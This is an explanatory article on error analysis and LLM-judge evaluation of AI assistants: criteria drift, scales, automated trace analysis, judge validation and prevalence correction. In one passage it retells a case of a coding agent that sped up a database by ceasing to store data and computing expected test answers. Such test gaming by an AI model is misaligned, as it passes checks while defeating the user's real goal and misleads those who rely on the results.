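None of these statistics can show that the shared standard is right. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made LLM judges agree more with one another but not more with people. Human reviewers can also share a mistake, especially if they work in the same office.

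### The study that named criteria drift

A single reviewer's standard can also change from one trace to the next. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching people use their tool, EvalGen. EvalGen suggests criteria for an LLM application, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and uses those marks to choose automatic checks.

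The researchers recruited nine practitioners through Twitter, all of whom had built LLM applications. The test application used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to put together a set of checks while thinking aloud. The researchers then analysed the transcripts with open and axial coding.

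Seven participants chose criteria before grading anything, and two graded first. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two began by failing any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and wondered whether a rule against hashtags should forbid that.

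Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. One instead twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with previous grades. That participant's labels would have looked more reliable but reflected their opinion less accurately.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria for judging outputs before people have judged some. Their evidence is limited for such a strong claim. The study followed nine people who spent less than an hour on a task that was not their own, and it had no comparison group that wrote detailed criteria first. Someone who had worked on the same task for years might have changed their mind less.

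A rubric written before anyone reads outputs will probably be incomplete. In an ethnographic study, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts made their criteria more descriptive while reviewing them, then found disagreements between their assessments of a chatbot's answers and an LLM judge's. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticises evaluation tools that still ask users for criteria at the start.

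People may also change a judgement when they learn how things turned out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed eight people through 182 conversations with LLMs over two weeks and asked them to rate the answers again later. Some revised their ratings after trying the advice, such as a recipe, or checking it elsewhere. The shop's reviewer would do the same if she passed a conversation about a refund and later found out the money never arrived.

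In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that it would come up again. Agreement between the two ratings was only moderate (0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, and the importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change detectably. Despite the title, this is better evidence that experts are inconsistent than that their standards drift in one direction.

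### Comparing one month with the next

Failures are harder to track over time when a reviewer's standards change. If the shop's reviewer finds 9 unhelpful answers in 100 traces one month and 14 the next, the assistant may have become worse or the reviewer may have become stricter.

*AI Evals* accepts that scores may stop being comparable as a set of evals changes, and suggests tracking business measures, such as how many customers leave, over longer periods. Those measures also depend on prices, competitors and the season, so they are weak evidence of whether the assistant's answers improved.

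A more direct solution is to have people judge some of the same items again. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the researchers also rated ideas from an AI system before and after it had been adjusted to their preferences. The later ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the unchanged idea's score had also risen, by 0.44 points. After a correction for each person's change, the apparent improvement became a difference of −0.16 (95% interval −0.77 to 0.45), so a small real gain is still possible.

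The shop's team could mix last month's 100 traces into the new batch without marking them as old. Suppose the reviewer now fails 13 of them, where she failed 9 before. The team should then compare the new batch's 14 failures with 13, not 9, and most of the apparent decline came from her stricter standard. Rereading old traces is worthwhile mainly for failures that involve judgement, and is unnecessary for simple checks such as whether the assistant confirmed a cancellation after an error.

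Teams can also let the criteria change while they are discovering failures, then freeze the definitions before they start counting. Goldfarb and colleagues do something similar, revising their standards while the experts are still labelling and freezing them before tuning an automatic judge, so that nobody can improve the judge's score by changing what the labels mean.

### Pass/fail, 1–5 ratings and partial credit

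Husain and Shankar prefer pass/fail labels to ratings from 1 to 5. They argue that reviewers who use ratings disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, choose middle values to avoid hard decisions, and take longer. They also say that ratings require larger samples to detect a difference.

The last argument holds only if people use the scale inconsistently. If raters are as careful with a graded scale as with pass/fail, the graded score carries more information. When scores follow a bell curve, splitting them at the middle into pass and fail means a team needs about 57% more cases to detect the same small improvement.

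The evidence is mixed on whether judges agree more when they have fewer labels to choose from. When *ResearchRubrics* (2025) replaced three-level labels with two-level ones, agreement between people and LLM judges rose by about 20 percentage points. Part of that gain is automatic, because two labels leave judges fewer ways to differ. Human raters in *ProactBench* (2026) used the labels fail, partial and pass and reached an alpha of 0.69, so people can apply a middle label fairly consistently. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people rated text more consistently on finer scales than on binary ones. In the paper's own experiment, the averaged ratings of 12 graduate students were highly reliable on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, but the experiment did not test pass/fail.

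Raters may also use only part of a longer scale. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated an LLM's summaries of court judgments from 1 to 5 and gave most items the same high rating. Their exact agreement ranged from 64% to 100% across criteria, but the scores barely distinguished better summaries from worse ones.

Whether a scale or a yes-or-no label works better probably depends on what the team is judging. Clarity comes in degrees, so a scale may suit it. Most failure modes in a good taxonomy are specific enough for a yes or no, which error analysis needs in order to count them.

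Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. Its example is a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, which is better than one that fails immediately. Evaluators can give partial credit and still use pass/fail labels if they label each part separately. The shop's team could check separately whether the assistant found the right order, cancelled it and reported the result truthfully. Husain and Shankar also suggest separate checks for tracking gradual improvement, and add a "pass-all" rate, the share of cases that pass every check.

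A developer can use the separate results to see which step needs work. The pass-all rate is closer to what customers experience, since finding an order does little for the customer if the assistant then fails to cancel it. Adding up the checks can mislead, because two assistants can both get 2 out of 3 when only one did what the customer wanted. One finds the right order, fails to cancel it and admits this. The other cancels the right order but wrongly says that it couldn't.

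### Outside labellers and non-experts

*AI Evals* says outsourcing error analysis to labelling firms is usually a big mistake, because outside labellers don't know the product or its users, and the team misses what it would have learned by reading the traces. Husain and Shankar make exceptions for mechanical tasks, such as checking whether a text contains a phone number, and for work like translation that requires skill but little product knowledge. They also don't object to hiring experts the team lacks. AnkiHub, for example, hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate its system's medical content.

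Goldfarb and colleagues argue for outside evaluation because companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework". Credibility matters more to a regulator or customer who needs to trust the result than to a team trying to find out what to repair. Each side recommends roughly what it sells, since Forum AI offers independent evaluation and Husain and Shankar train in-house teams. Both sides agree that labellers without domain knowledge are a poor substitute for experts. In Goldfarb and colleagues' example, a novice may judge a medical answer by its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it recognises an emergency.

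Non-experts can still find many problems. Husain says he has noticed, even in specialised fields, chatbots that lose track when people split a thought over several text messages, assistants that don't ask for clarification when a request is obviously vague, and products that make users type when a button would be easier. Engineers tend to notice retrieval and tool errors, while product managers notice unmet expectations, so *AI Evals* suggests they read traces together at the start. The expert should decide questions such as whether a dose is safe. When the expert has little time, a colleague can ask them to think aloud while reading a handful of traces, and can write down what they check.

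### What the reviewer sees

Reviewers can only judge what they see on the screen. *AI Evals* recommends building a product-specific review tool that shows emails as emails, keeps the necessary context on one page, and collapses less important details. Husain says that teams with custom tools often iterate about ten times faster, though this is his impression from his work, not a measurement.

Collapsing details can hide a failure. If the tool calls were collapsed, a reviewer would probably pass the shop's false confirmation. Husain and Shankar also advise showing the outcome next to the trace, so the reviewer can check whether an appointment exists instead of whether a tool call succeeded. For the shop, showing that order 1182 is still active would expose the failure even to someone who can't read a tool call.

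Giving reviewers more context may also reduce disagreement. In the HealthBench data, Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording in the user's question more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. The effect explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Still, HealthBench's physicians could not look up what the user had left out, whereas the shop's reviewer can open the customer's order history.

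Some information can distract reviewers. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied on surface cues, such as an answer's length and number of references, and merged separate criteria into a few general impressions. They still disagreed even after the researchers simplified the task. Scores from automatic checks and other people's labels could also sway reviewers. *AI Evals* suggests displaying evaluation scores and reviewer information in the tool, which could conflict with its advice that reviewers label independently. The tool can follow both recommendations by showing this information only after the reviewer has saved a judgement.

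Tiredness also affects labels, and Anthropic lists it among the weaknesses of reading transcripts by hand. To reduce it, Husain and Shankar suggest keyboard shortcuts, a progress counter and, if reviewers are rushing, fewer traces. A team can also shuffle the order for each reviewer so the same conversations don't always come last.

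## How much of the reading can a language model do?

A reviewer might read 200 of the shop's 10,000 monthly conversations. A language model can read all of them, and several companies sell tools that do this. The reading involves noticing problems in traces, grouping the notes on them, applying the finished failure taxonomy to more traces, and checking whether a pattern seen in a few traces holds for the rest. Models are better at some of these jobs than at others.

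### Noticing problems

In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models explain failures that people have already found. They wrote down what was wrong with 297 faulty outputs from tasks such as translation, school mathematics and answering questions from retrieved documents. They then gave a model each request, the faulty output and a correct answer, and asked it to name the most important issue. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether this explanation matched the human one.

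Explanations from the best model, Qwen-2.5-32B, matched in 69% of cases, compared with 66% for GPT-4o and 31% for the smallest model. Results also varied widely by task. GPT-4o explained 94% of the failures in turning pizza orders into structured data, but only 19% of those in answering questions from a lifestyle forum.

This task was easier than reading the shop's traces. Every output was faulty, so the models never had to recognise a good one. They could also compare each output with a correct answer, which most applications don't have, and the researchers had left out cases with more than one issue. However, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much stronger.

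Models of that period did far worse on long traces. On TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark that tests whether a model can locate the errors in an agent's trace, the best models scored only 11%. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues cite this score in *Insights Generator* (2026) to argue that diagnosing single traces remains hard, but it is weak evidence about models released since.

A model can be useful as an extra reader even if it doesn't catch everything. If it finds half of the problems that a reviewer overlooks, it helps the team, provided the false alarms don't take too long to dismiss. If the model is the only reader, the team can't tell which problems the model missed.

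### Grouping notes

Chirkova and colleagues also had models group the explanations into types of issue. The model takes one explanation at a time and assigns it to a type already on the list or, if none fits, adds a new type with a name and a short description. The researchers compared this method with giving the model all the explanations in one prompt.

They measured agreement with a person's grouping by the adjusted Rand index, which looks at every pair of items and asks whether both groupings put the two together. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance, so 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance:

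ARI = (S − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N)

Here N is the number of pairs, A and B are the numbers that each grouping puts together, and S is the number that both put together. Suppose the shop's reviewer sorts 12 notes into false confirmations, wrong orders and unclear messages, with four notes in each. A model merges the first two groups into "order problems" and keeps the third unchanged. Then N = 66, A = 18, B = 34 and S = 18, and the index is about 0.52.

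GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 0.13 to 0.17 on the real failures, far worse than in this example. They scored much higher, between 0.63 and 0.83, on artificial notes that GPT-4o had produced by rewording a known set of issues. When GPT-4o grouped all the artificial notes in one prompt, its score fell from 1 with 100 notes to 0.05 with 1,000, while the one-at-a-time method had no such drop.

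The low scores on real failures don't show that models are bad at grouping a person's notes, because the models were grouping GPT-4o's explanations. About a third of those explanations didn't match the human ones, which caused some of the disagreement. Two people would also group the same notes somewhat differently. The artificial notes give a better idea of how well models group clear notes, although rewordings of one issue are probably easier to match than a reviewer's notes on different conversations.

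The names that models choose for errors are another problem, because a developer can't tell from them what to fix. Where a person wrote that the output was in English instead of Russian, GPT-4o wrote "Language Preservation Failure". It also grouped wrong pizza toppings and wrong variables under "Entity Mislabeling". The label "temporal issues" at Nurture Boss had the same fault.

Another difficulty is that similarity can form chains. Cancelling the wrong order resembles looking up the wrong order, which resembles an order look-up that times out, but the first and last have little in common. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds and groups the failures of AI agents. The program splits a group unless its members are, on average, clearly more similar to one another than any of them is to a failure outside the group. This rule raised agreement with a reference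 from 78.0% to 91.8%, but the reference was also a model's judgement, so the improvement partly reflects consistency between models.

ProbeAgent produced 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures, or one for every 2.3. The failures came from 22 combinations of models and agent software, so a single product would have fewer descriptions, but a team that wants under 10 main failure modes would still have to merge many of them.

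Practitioners are fairly comfortable using models to group notes. Lenny's Newsletter suggests letting an LLM make a first grouping, as long as a human expert reviews it. Langfuse, which sells monitoring software, has a coding agent cluster the notes and calculate failure rates while the user makes "the domain calls". This seems reasonable mainly because grouping mistakes are easy to find. A reviewer can check the grouping of 40 notes in a few minutes, whereas checking whether a model overlooked a problem means reading the traces again.

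### Applying a finished taxonomy

Once a taxonomy has clear definitions, a model can mark each trace yes or no for every failure mode. Huang and colleagues tested something close to this by showing annotators failures paired with descriptions. The annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions that ProbeAgent had assigned and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar ones that it had not. In about one case in six, they thought a similar description fitted too. A team should therefore ask the model about each failure mode separately instead of asking for the best match. Otherwise, when two categories overlap, the counts will depend on which one the model picks.

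A model's accuracy depends heavily on which failure it has to detect, as it did for the benchmark scanners that Mohl and colleagues built. A model that detects missed handoffs well may still be poor at detecting invented services, so the team has to validate each check against a person's labels.

A model given a fixed list of failure modes also can't identify one that isn't on it. Manglik and colleagues make this point about tools that classify known failure types. If the shop adds gift cards and the assistant starts inventing their expiry dates, the counts for the old categories may not change.

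### Testing a pattern on every trace

Models have a clearer advantage when someone has a specific suspicion but too few traces to test it. Suppose the shop's reviewer reads 100 traces, finds four in which the assistant cancelled the wrong order, and notices that all four customers had two similar orders. The assistant handled two other customers with similar orders correctly, so its failure rate with such customers is 4 out of 6, with a Wilson interval of 30% to 90%. Suppose a model or code then finds all 600 such customers in the month's 10,000 traces. If the assistant cancelled the wrong order for 400 of them, the interval narrows to roughly 63% to 70%, assuming the labels are right.

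Manglik and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, built Insights Generator, a system that both proposes patterns in traces and tests them. A coordinating agent splits a question such as "why do these runs fail?" into parts. Agents called scouts read a small sample of traces and propose patterns. Other agents, called investigators, each test one pattern. An investigator has a model extract the relevant feature from every trace, saves the results as a column in a table, and uses code to compare groups such as successful and failed runs. It then labels the pattern confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The final report includes only confirmed patterns, each with its prevalence and supporting traces.

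The agents mostly work with tables and summaries instead of the raw text, so the collection of traces can be larger than a model could take in at once. The step in which a model extracts features from each trace seems to matter most. On the same budget, a coding agent that used the reports solved 34 of 144 test tasks with the full system and 19 without this step.

Manglik and colleagues give an example from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions. In 94 of the 112 wrong answers for which the agent had used Python, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. The agent cross-checked its work in 19 traces and never detected the mistake. Statistics over a whole collection can mislead even if every label is correct, and both of these figures are less striking than they look. If code runs and the answer is still wrong, a wrong method is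 the most likely explanation. And if those 19 traces all ended in wrong answers, a successful check would probably have led to a right answer and so removed its trace from the group.

Testing many patterns also risks confirming some that are false. If a team tests 40 false patterns at the usual 5% significance level, about two will pass by chance. The team can guard against this by checking a confirmed pattern on the next month's traces before acting on it.

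### Do such reports help people?

Manglik and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with professional engineers who develop LLM agents. Each engineer received a report on an agent's failures, without knowing which system had written it, and had a fixed time to improve the agent's software. The rival reports came from Claude Code with several subagents. The researchers then measured the agent's success on tasks the engineers had not seen. They repeated the test with a coding agent in place of the engineers.

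| Test | Original agent | No report | Rival report | Insights Generator report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet tasks, 6 engineers per report | 27.0% | not tested | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Long professional tasks, 8 engineers per report | 19.4% | not tested | 18.4% | 20.5% |
| Spreadsheet tasks, coding agent | 41–44% | 78% | 79% | 84% |

On the spreadsheet tasks, engineers using Insights Generator's report improved the agent by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 points for those using the rival report (p = 0.016). On the longer tasks, the gain was about one point (one or two of the 144 tasks), and the difference between the reports was not quite significant (p = 0.053).

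The study had no engineers who worked without a report, so the 30.4 points can't be attributed to the report alone. The coding agent's results suggest that this missing comparison matters a lot. With neither a report nor any traces, the agent nearly doubled the success rate by reading and changing the software. Insights Generator's reports added about six points more, averaged over two trials, and in one trial they added nothing.

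The experiment compares only two reports, because all six engineers in a group received the same one. The p-value is therefore fairly good evidence that one report was more useful than the other, but it doesn't show how often Insights Generator would write the better report. Measuring that would require several reports from each system.

Twelve experts scored the reports' individual findings almost equally, at 4.25 out of 5 for Insights Generator and 4.22 for its rival, but agreed very little with one another (Krippendorff's alpha 0.10). Claude Opus 4.6 compared whole reports and clearly preferred Insights Generator. The systems themselves also ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but a model from another company ranked them similarly.

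An analysis of the spreadsheet tasks or the exam questions cost about $44 on average and took 48 minutes. The longer tasks cost about $174 per round, and the system produced no clear gain for the coding agent when the researchers capped spending at $50 or less. Running the system on a cheaper open model lowered the cost to between $8 and $19.

A product team would face a harder problem than this study did. Benchmark runs come with grades, so the investigators could compare successes with failures from the start, but the shop has no grades unless someone reads the conversations. The experiment also had no engineers who spent the time reading 100 traces instead of a report, so the results can't show that a report replaces reading the traces.

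### Running the agent again

Reading can suggest why an agent failed, and an experiment can then test that explanation. ProbeAgent runs such experiments automatically. When an agent fails a task, a model proposes the cause and the condition that triggers it. ProbeAgent then builds at least three new tasks that keep the condition but change details such as the subject or the file format. Huang and colleagues call these tasks siblings. If an agent computed a total from a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling might ask for a report from a database. A model judges whether the agent repeats the mistake on the siblings.

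If the mistake recurs in at least two-thirds of the siblings, ProbeAgent attributes it to the agent's behaviour. If it never recurs, ProbeAgent treats it as specific to the original task. Anything in between counts as weak evidence.

The shop's team could use this method to test its suspicion about similar orders. It would create test accounts with two kettles, two lamps or two pairs of shoes, ask the assistant to cancel one, and see whether it picks the older order each time. The team should also run the same requests with only one order per account. Otherwise, a fault that affects every cancellation would seem to depend on similar orders.

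A mistake that ProbeAgent counts as recurring may still be infrequent. ProbeAgent counts a sibling as a recurrence if the mistake happens in at least one attempt. With three attempts at each of three siblings, a mistake that happens in only 30% of attempts has a 73% chance of recurring in at least two siblings, which meets the two-thirds threshold. The trigger may also be rare among users. ProbeAgent starts from 14 benchmark tasks, so its results show what can go wrong with an agent, but a team needs its own traffic to learn how often it does.

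The program also depends on its artificial tasks being fair. Each task must have a reference solution that passes, and an agent that does nothing must fail it. A separate model then looks for shortcuts and missing instructions. This review found invalid tasks that had passed the automatic checks.

### The dispute of September 2026

Commercial tools increasingly do all of the reading. Arize (2026), comparing its own product with two competitors, says these tools are starting to use AI to investigate failures, which engineers used to do by reading logs. Husain and Shankar complain that eval tools push people towards generic metrics and fully automated evals before they have looked at their data. They don't object to automatic grouping, provided someone has reviewed the traces first. In *What gaps in eval tooling should I be prepared to fill myself?* (2025), they tell buyers to check whether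 a tool can cluster similar issues after that review.

On September 28, 2026, Anthropic published guidance for Claude Code that covers much of the same ground. Martin (2026), in *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude*, describes one command that builds an eval and another that uses it to improve the application. Claude interviews the developer and looks for test inputs, starting with production transcripts, then bug reports, then cases the developer writes by hand, and finally cases Claude makes up from the code. It then proposes a scoring method and pauses at several points for approval.

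Two days later, Husain (2026), in *Claude’s new auto eval tool*, reported on a trial with the developer Isaac Flath, using traces from an apartment-leasing assistant. Claude first listed several possible failures they could turn into an eval and recommended the rules for transferring calls. Neither man had read the conversations yet, so they couldn't tell whether call transfers were a problem or worth the effort. They accepted the recommendation because they thought a typical user would.

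The resulting check failed the assistant for any of four errors: asking for confirmation more than once or not at all, speaking between the caller's consent and the transfer, speaking during or after the transfer, or mentioning aloud how its tools work. Husain thought only the first needed an LLM judge and would have used ordinary code for the others. A single result for all four also makes changes hard to interpret. If a new prompt stops the assistant from asking twice but makes it talk during transfers, the score may stay the same.

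Claude's requests for approval were a weak safeguard. At one point it showed only totals for each label and asked whether any case should have been scored differently, which nobody could answer without seeing the cases. Husain also disliked reading long conversations in a text file and reporting corrections in a separate chat, and eventually asked Claude to build a review page.

Still, Husain was impressed by the problems Claude found, including faults in handoffs to humans, formatting and voice calls. He called it the strongest performance he had seen from a tool that looks for issues in one go, and said it found some that other automatic approaches had missed. He gives no counts, so it is unclear how many of the problems it reported were real or how many it missed.

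Both sides have something to sell, but they disagree less than the review's criticisms suggest. Husain agrees with most of Anthropic's principles, including sampling real data, and the tool's creator told Husain he would make changes. They disagree mainly about whether the model or a person should go first. Anthropic's tool proposed failures and then asked a person to choose, while Shankar's method, as Husain summarises it, starts with human review.

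Husain's order makes more sense for deciding what to fix, since a list of possible failures doesn't show how often each occurs. Anthropic's order may be fine for a team that already knows its problem from support tickets and wants a test for it quickly.

### Can a model know what the team wants?

Husain and Shankar explained on Lenny's Podcast (2025) that they have a person read first mainly because a model lacks the product context to know whether a behaviour is wrong. The leasing assistant's offer of a virtual tour looks helpful to anyone who doesn't know that the property gives tours only in person.

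In that example the model lacks a fact that the team can supply. Chirkova and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the software had cut off an answer at a length limit. GPT-4o described the answer as incomplete but didn't identify the limit as the cause. Access to the application's settings would probably help more here than a stronger model.

Other mistakes in the same study were failures of reasoning. One automatic check failed because it looked for a name in Russian and the output gave it in English. GPT-4o attributed the failure to extra text in the output, although extra text can't stop the check from finding a matching name. Stronger models should make fewer such mistakes, so these mistakes are becoming a weaker argument against automation.

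Stronger models can also infer many standards that nobody wrote down. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells a story from the computer scientist Ion Stoica about a coding agent that made a simple database six times faster. The database had stopped storing data, because the test values followed a pattern and it could calculate the expected answers. The written requirements never stated that it had to store what users gave it. Lorica uses the case to illustrate the gap between what people want and what they write down. But anyone who reads the code can see that a database that stores nothing is useless, and a capable model should see it too. Husain's trial also supports this, since Claude found real problems in the leasing assistant before he and Flath had reviewed any conversations.

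A stronger model, like a newly hired reviewer, can't look up a decision that the team hasn't made, such as whether sending every refund request to a human frustrates too many customers. Because of criteria drift, the team may settle such questions only while reading outputs. The company still has to choose, though a model can predict what most companies would choose and raise the question with the expert.

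Writing down the expert's decisions also makes them easier to pass on. According to AI Engineer's summary of a talk at AI Engineer Europe 2026, a speaker named Hetzel suggested having coding agents study the reasons reviewers gave for bad ratings. The aim is to turn those reasons into explicit descriptions of failures, then automate judgements that had depended on a few experts. This works for questions the experts have already met, but a new product or a new kind of customer brings new ones.

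A team can test how much the missing context matters for its own product. The expert labels 100 new traces, and a model and a colleague separately label the same traces after reading the expert's earlier notes. If the model agrees with the expert about as often as the colleague does, the expert's unstated standards hinder the model no more than they hinder a person. The team should also check which traces each got wrong, because a model that misses every dangerous answer could have the same agreement rate as a colleague who misses a few trivial ones.

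### How early suggestions bias the reader

Even good suggestions can distort a review if they come too early, just as a ready-made checklist can. If Claude's list starts with call transfers, a reviewer may check every transfer carefully and hardly notice that the assistant quoted the wrong rent.

Psychologists call the pull of a first suggestion anchoring. In an experiment from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65, even though everyone could see that the number was irrelevant. A model's label comes with a plausible explanation, so it could well influence a reviewer more strongly, though estimating a percentage is a different task from judging a conversation.

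Showing reviewers a model's suggested labels can also make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a reviewer and a model would agree on 80 of 100 traces if they worked separately. If she sees the model's labels first and accepts half of the 20 she would have rejected, they will agree on 90. The team may then rely on the model more, although the model is no better and 10 of the reviewer's labels no longer reflect her own judgement.

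The simplest precaution is to hide the model's label until the reviewer has saved her own. Keeping both her original label and any later revision shows how often the model influenced her.

To measure how much the suggestions bias the reviewer, a team can hide them on a random half of the traces and compare the failures the reviewer records in each half. A small batch will reveal only a large effect. The team would need about 250 traces in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recorded failures from 25% to 15% of traces.

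## How are failure modes turned into automatic checks, and can the resulting rates be trusted?

Once a team has a list of failure modes, it can turn some of them into automatic checks that run after every change or on each day's traffic. *AI Evals* advises fixing obvious gaps first and automating checks only for the failures that persist, because many apparent failures break rules that nobody gave the model. The choice of what to automate also depends on the effort each check requires. A rule in ordinary code is easy to write and takes little compute to run, while an LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether an output passes or fails a stated criterion, needs a hundred or more labelled examples and regular maintenance.

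### A fix, a code check and a judge

The prompt for Nurture Boss's leasing assistant was missing the date. The software can insert it every time, and an ordinary software test can confirm that it is there. The team needs an eval for this only if the assistant still gets days wrong after the fix.

Code can check whether the assistant leaves a customer with two bookings when they ask to move a tour. The test gives a customer one tour, on Tuesday, and sends the message "Can I come on Thursday instead?" It then reads the booking table and passes only if the customer has exactly one tour and it is on Thursday. This follows Anthropic's advice to grade what an agent produced rather than the steps it took. An assistant that cancels the old tour and books a new one would pass this test, but would wrongly fail one that required a particular rescheduling tool.

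Missed handoffs to a human are harder for code to recognise, because customers ask for a person in countless ways and sometimes need one without asking. A short judge prompt could read:

> Check this conversation between a customer and an apartment-leasing assistant for one failure only: a missed handoff to a human.
>
> FAIL: the customer asks for a person, disputes a charge or wants a tour today, and the assistant carries on without transferring the conversation.
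>
> PASS: none of these situations arises, or the assistant transfers the conversation as soon as one does. A promise to transfer does not count unless the record shows a transfer.
>
> Ignore all other faults, such as wrong prices or a rude tone. Explain your decision in one sentence, then answer FAIL, PASS or UNKNOWN.

The prompt covers a single failure mode because, according to *AI Evals*, the most common mistake with judges is to have one check for too many kinds of error. OpenAI recommends having the judge reason before it scores. The UNKNOWN option follows Anthropic's advice to let a judge decline to give a verdict when it lacks information, though a person then has to read the conversations marked UNKNOWN.

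The judge also needs the relevant parts of the trace. For handoffs, it needs the messages and any transfer calls, but not the apartment listings the assistant retrieved. Husain and Shankar warn that extra material can make a judge worse, and suggest removing one piece at a time and checking whether the judge then agrees more often with the human labels.

### Comparing the judge with an expert

*AI Evals* recommends labelling 100 to 200 examples for each failure mode that needs a judge and splitting them into three sets. The training set, 10–20% of the examples, supplies cases that can go into the judge's prompt. The development set, 40–45%, shows where the judge and the expert disagree, so that the team can revise the prompt. The test set, the remaining 40–45%, is not used until the team has finished revising the prompt.

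Husain and Shankar would like the development and test sets to each contain at least 30 passes and 30 failures, or 120 examples in all. Because the two sets together hold at most 90% of the total, the team needs at least 134 examples, which is more than the lower end of Husain and Shankar's own range.

Failures are harder to collect than passes. If 8% of conversations contain a missed handoff, the team would need to review about 1,000 random conversations to find 80 examples, so it will have to search for likely ones. But searching for a phrase like "speak to a person" finds the failures that are easiest to recognise, so a judge tested on them will look better than it is.

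The team should use the test set only once. A judge's prompt, like the assistant's, can score well by luck on the examples the team used to choose it, and a fresh test set removes this bias. If the team revises the prompt because of the test result, the test set becomes a second development set, and the next final check needs newly labeled examples.

The test produces two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good outputs that it passes. "Positive" means failure, as in a medical test for a disease. If the judge catches 32 of 40 missed handoffs, its TPR is 80%, with a Wilson interval of about 65% to 90%.

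### Why plain agreement misleads

Suppose a judge with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 95% reads 10,000 conversations, and 1% of them contain the failure:

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No failure | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are right. The judge and the expert would agree on 95% of the conversations, but a program that passed every conversation would agree with the expert on 99% and catch no failures. For half of the alarms to be right, the TNR would have to be about 99.2%.

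Whether 14% is good enough depends on what the team does with the alarms. A reviewer looking for examples would find failures about 14 times as often in the flagged conversations as in random ones. But if the team used the judge as a guardrail, which blocks replies before customers see them, it would block 495 good replies along with 80 bad ones.

A judge can also agree with people most of the time and still miss most of the bad outputs. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty school programs. They recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught under 25% of the wrong feedback. If 90% of outputs were good, a judge that recognised 96% of the good ones and caught 25% of the bad ones would still agree with people 89% of the time.

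*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing between judges by Youden's J, which is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate, minus 1. J is 0 for a judge that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. The difference a judge measures between two systems' failure rates is the real difference multiplied by J. If a fix lowers the failure rate by 8 percentage points, a judge with a J of 0.75 will show a drop of 6 points.

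In one example from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 outputs break a rule. Judge A catches 76% of these and passes 85% of the good outputs, while judge B catches 57% and passes 92%. B matches the human labels more often (90% against 85%), but A has the higher J, the sum of a judge's two rates minus 1 (0.61 against 0.49). Collot and colleagues conclude that A is better for comparing systems.

A's advantage in this example is smaller than the difference in J implies, because A's additional alarms also make its rate noisier. Dividing J by the standard deviation of each judge's labels gives 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B, so a team would need nearly the same number of outputs to detect a small difference with either. B's alarms are also right more often (41% against 32%), which matters if a person has to read them. A team should look at both rates and decide how serious each kind of mistake is.

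### Correcting the flagged rate

The share of conversations a judge flags for a failure is a poor estimate of the share that contain it. In the table above, the judge flags 5.75%, almost six times the true rate. Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it in 1978.

The judge flags a share TPR of the failures and a share 1 − TNR of the good outputs. If θ is the true failure rate, then

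flagged rate = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 12% of the leasing assistant's conversations, with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 95%. The estimated true failure rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. Of every 100 conversations, the judge flags about 7.5 real failures and 4.5 good conversations, and misses another 1.9 failures.

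*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to LLM judges, and the Python library *judgy* calculates it. Both use "positive" for a correct output, so their TPR is the TNR here, and their formula gives the pass rate rather than the failure rate. Accidentally swapping TPR and TNR in the leasing example would produce an estimate of −11%.

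### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

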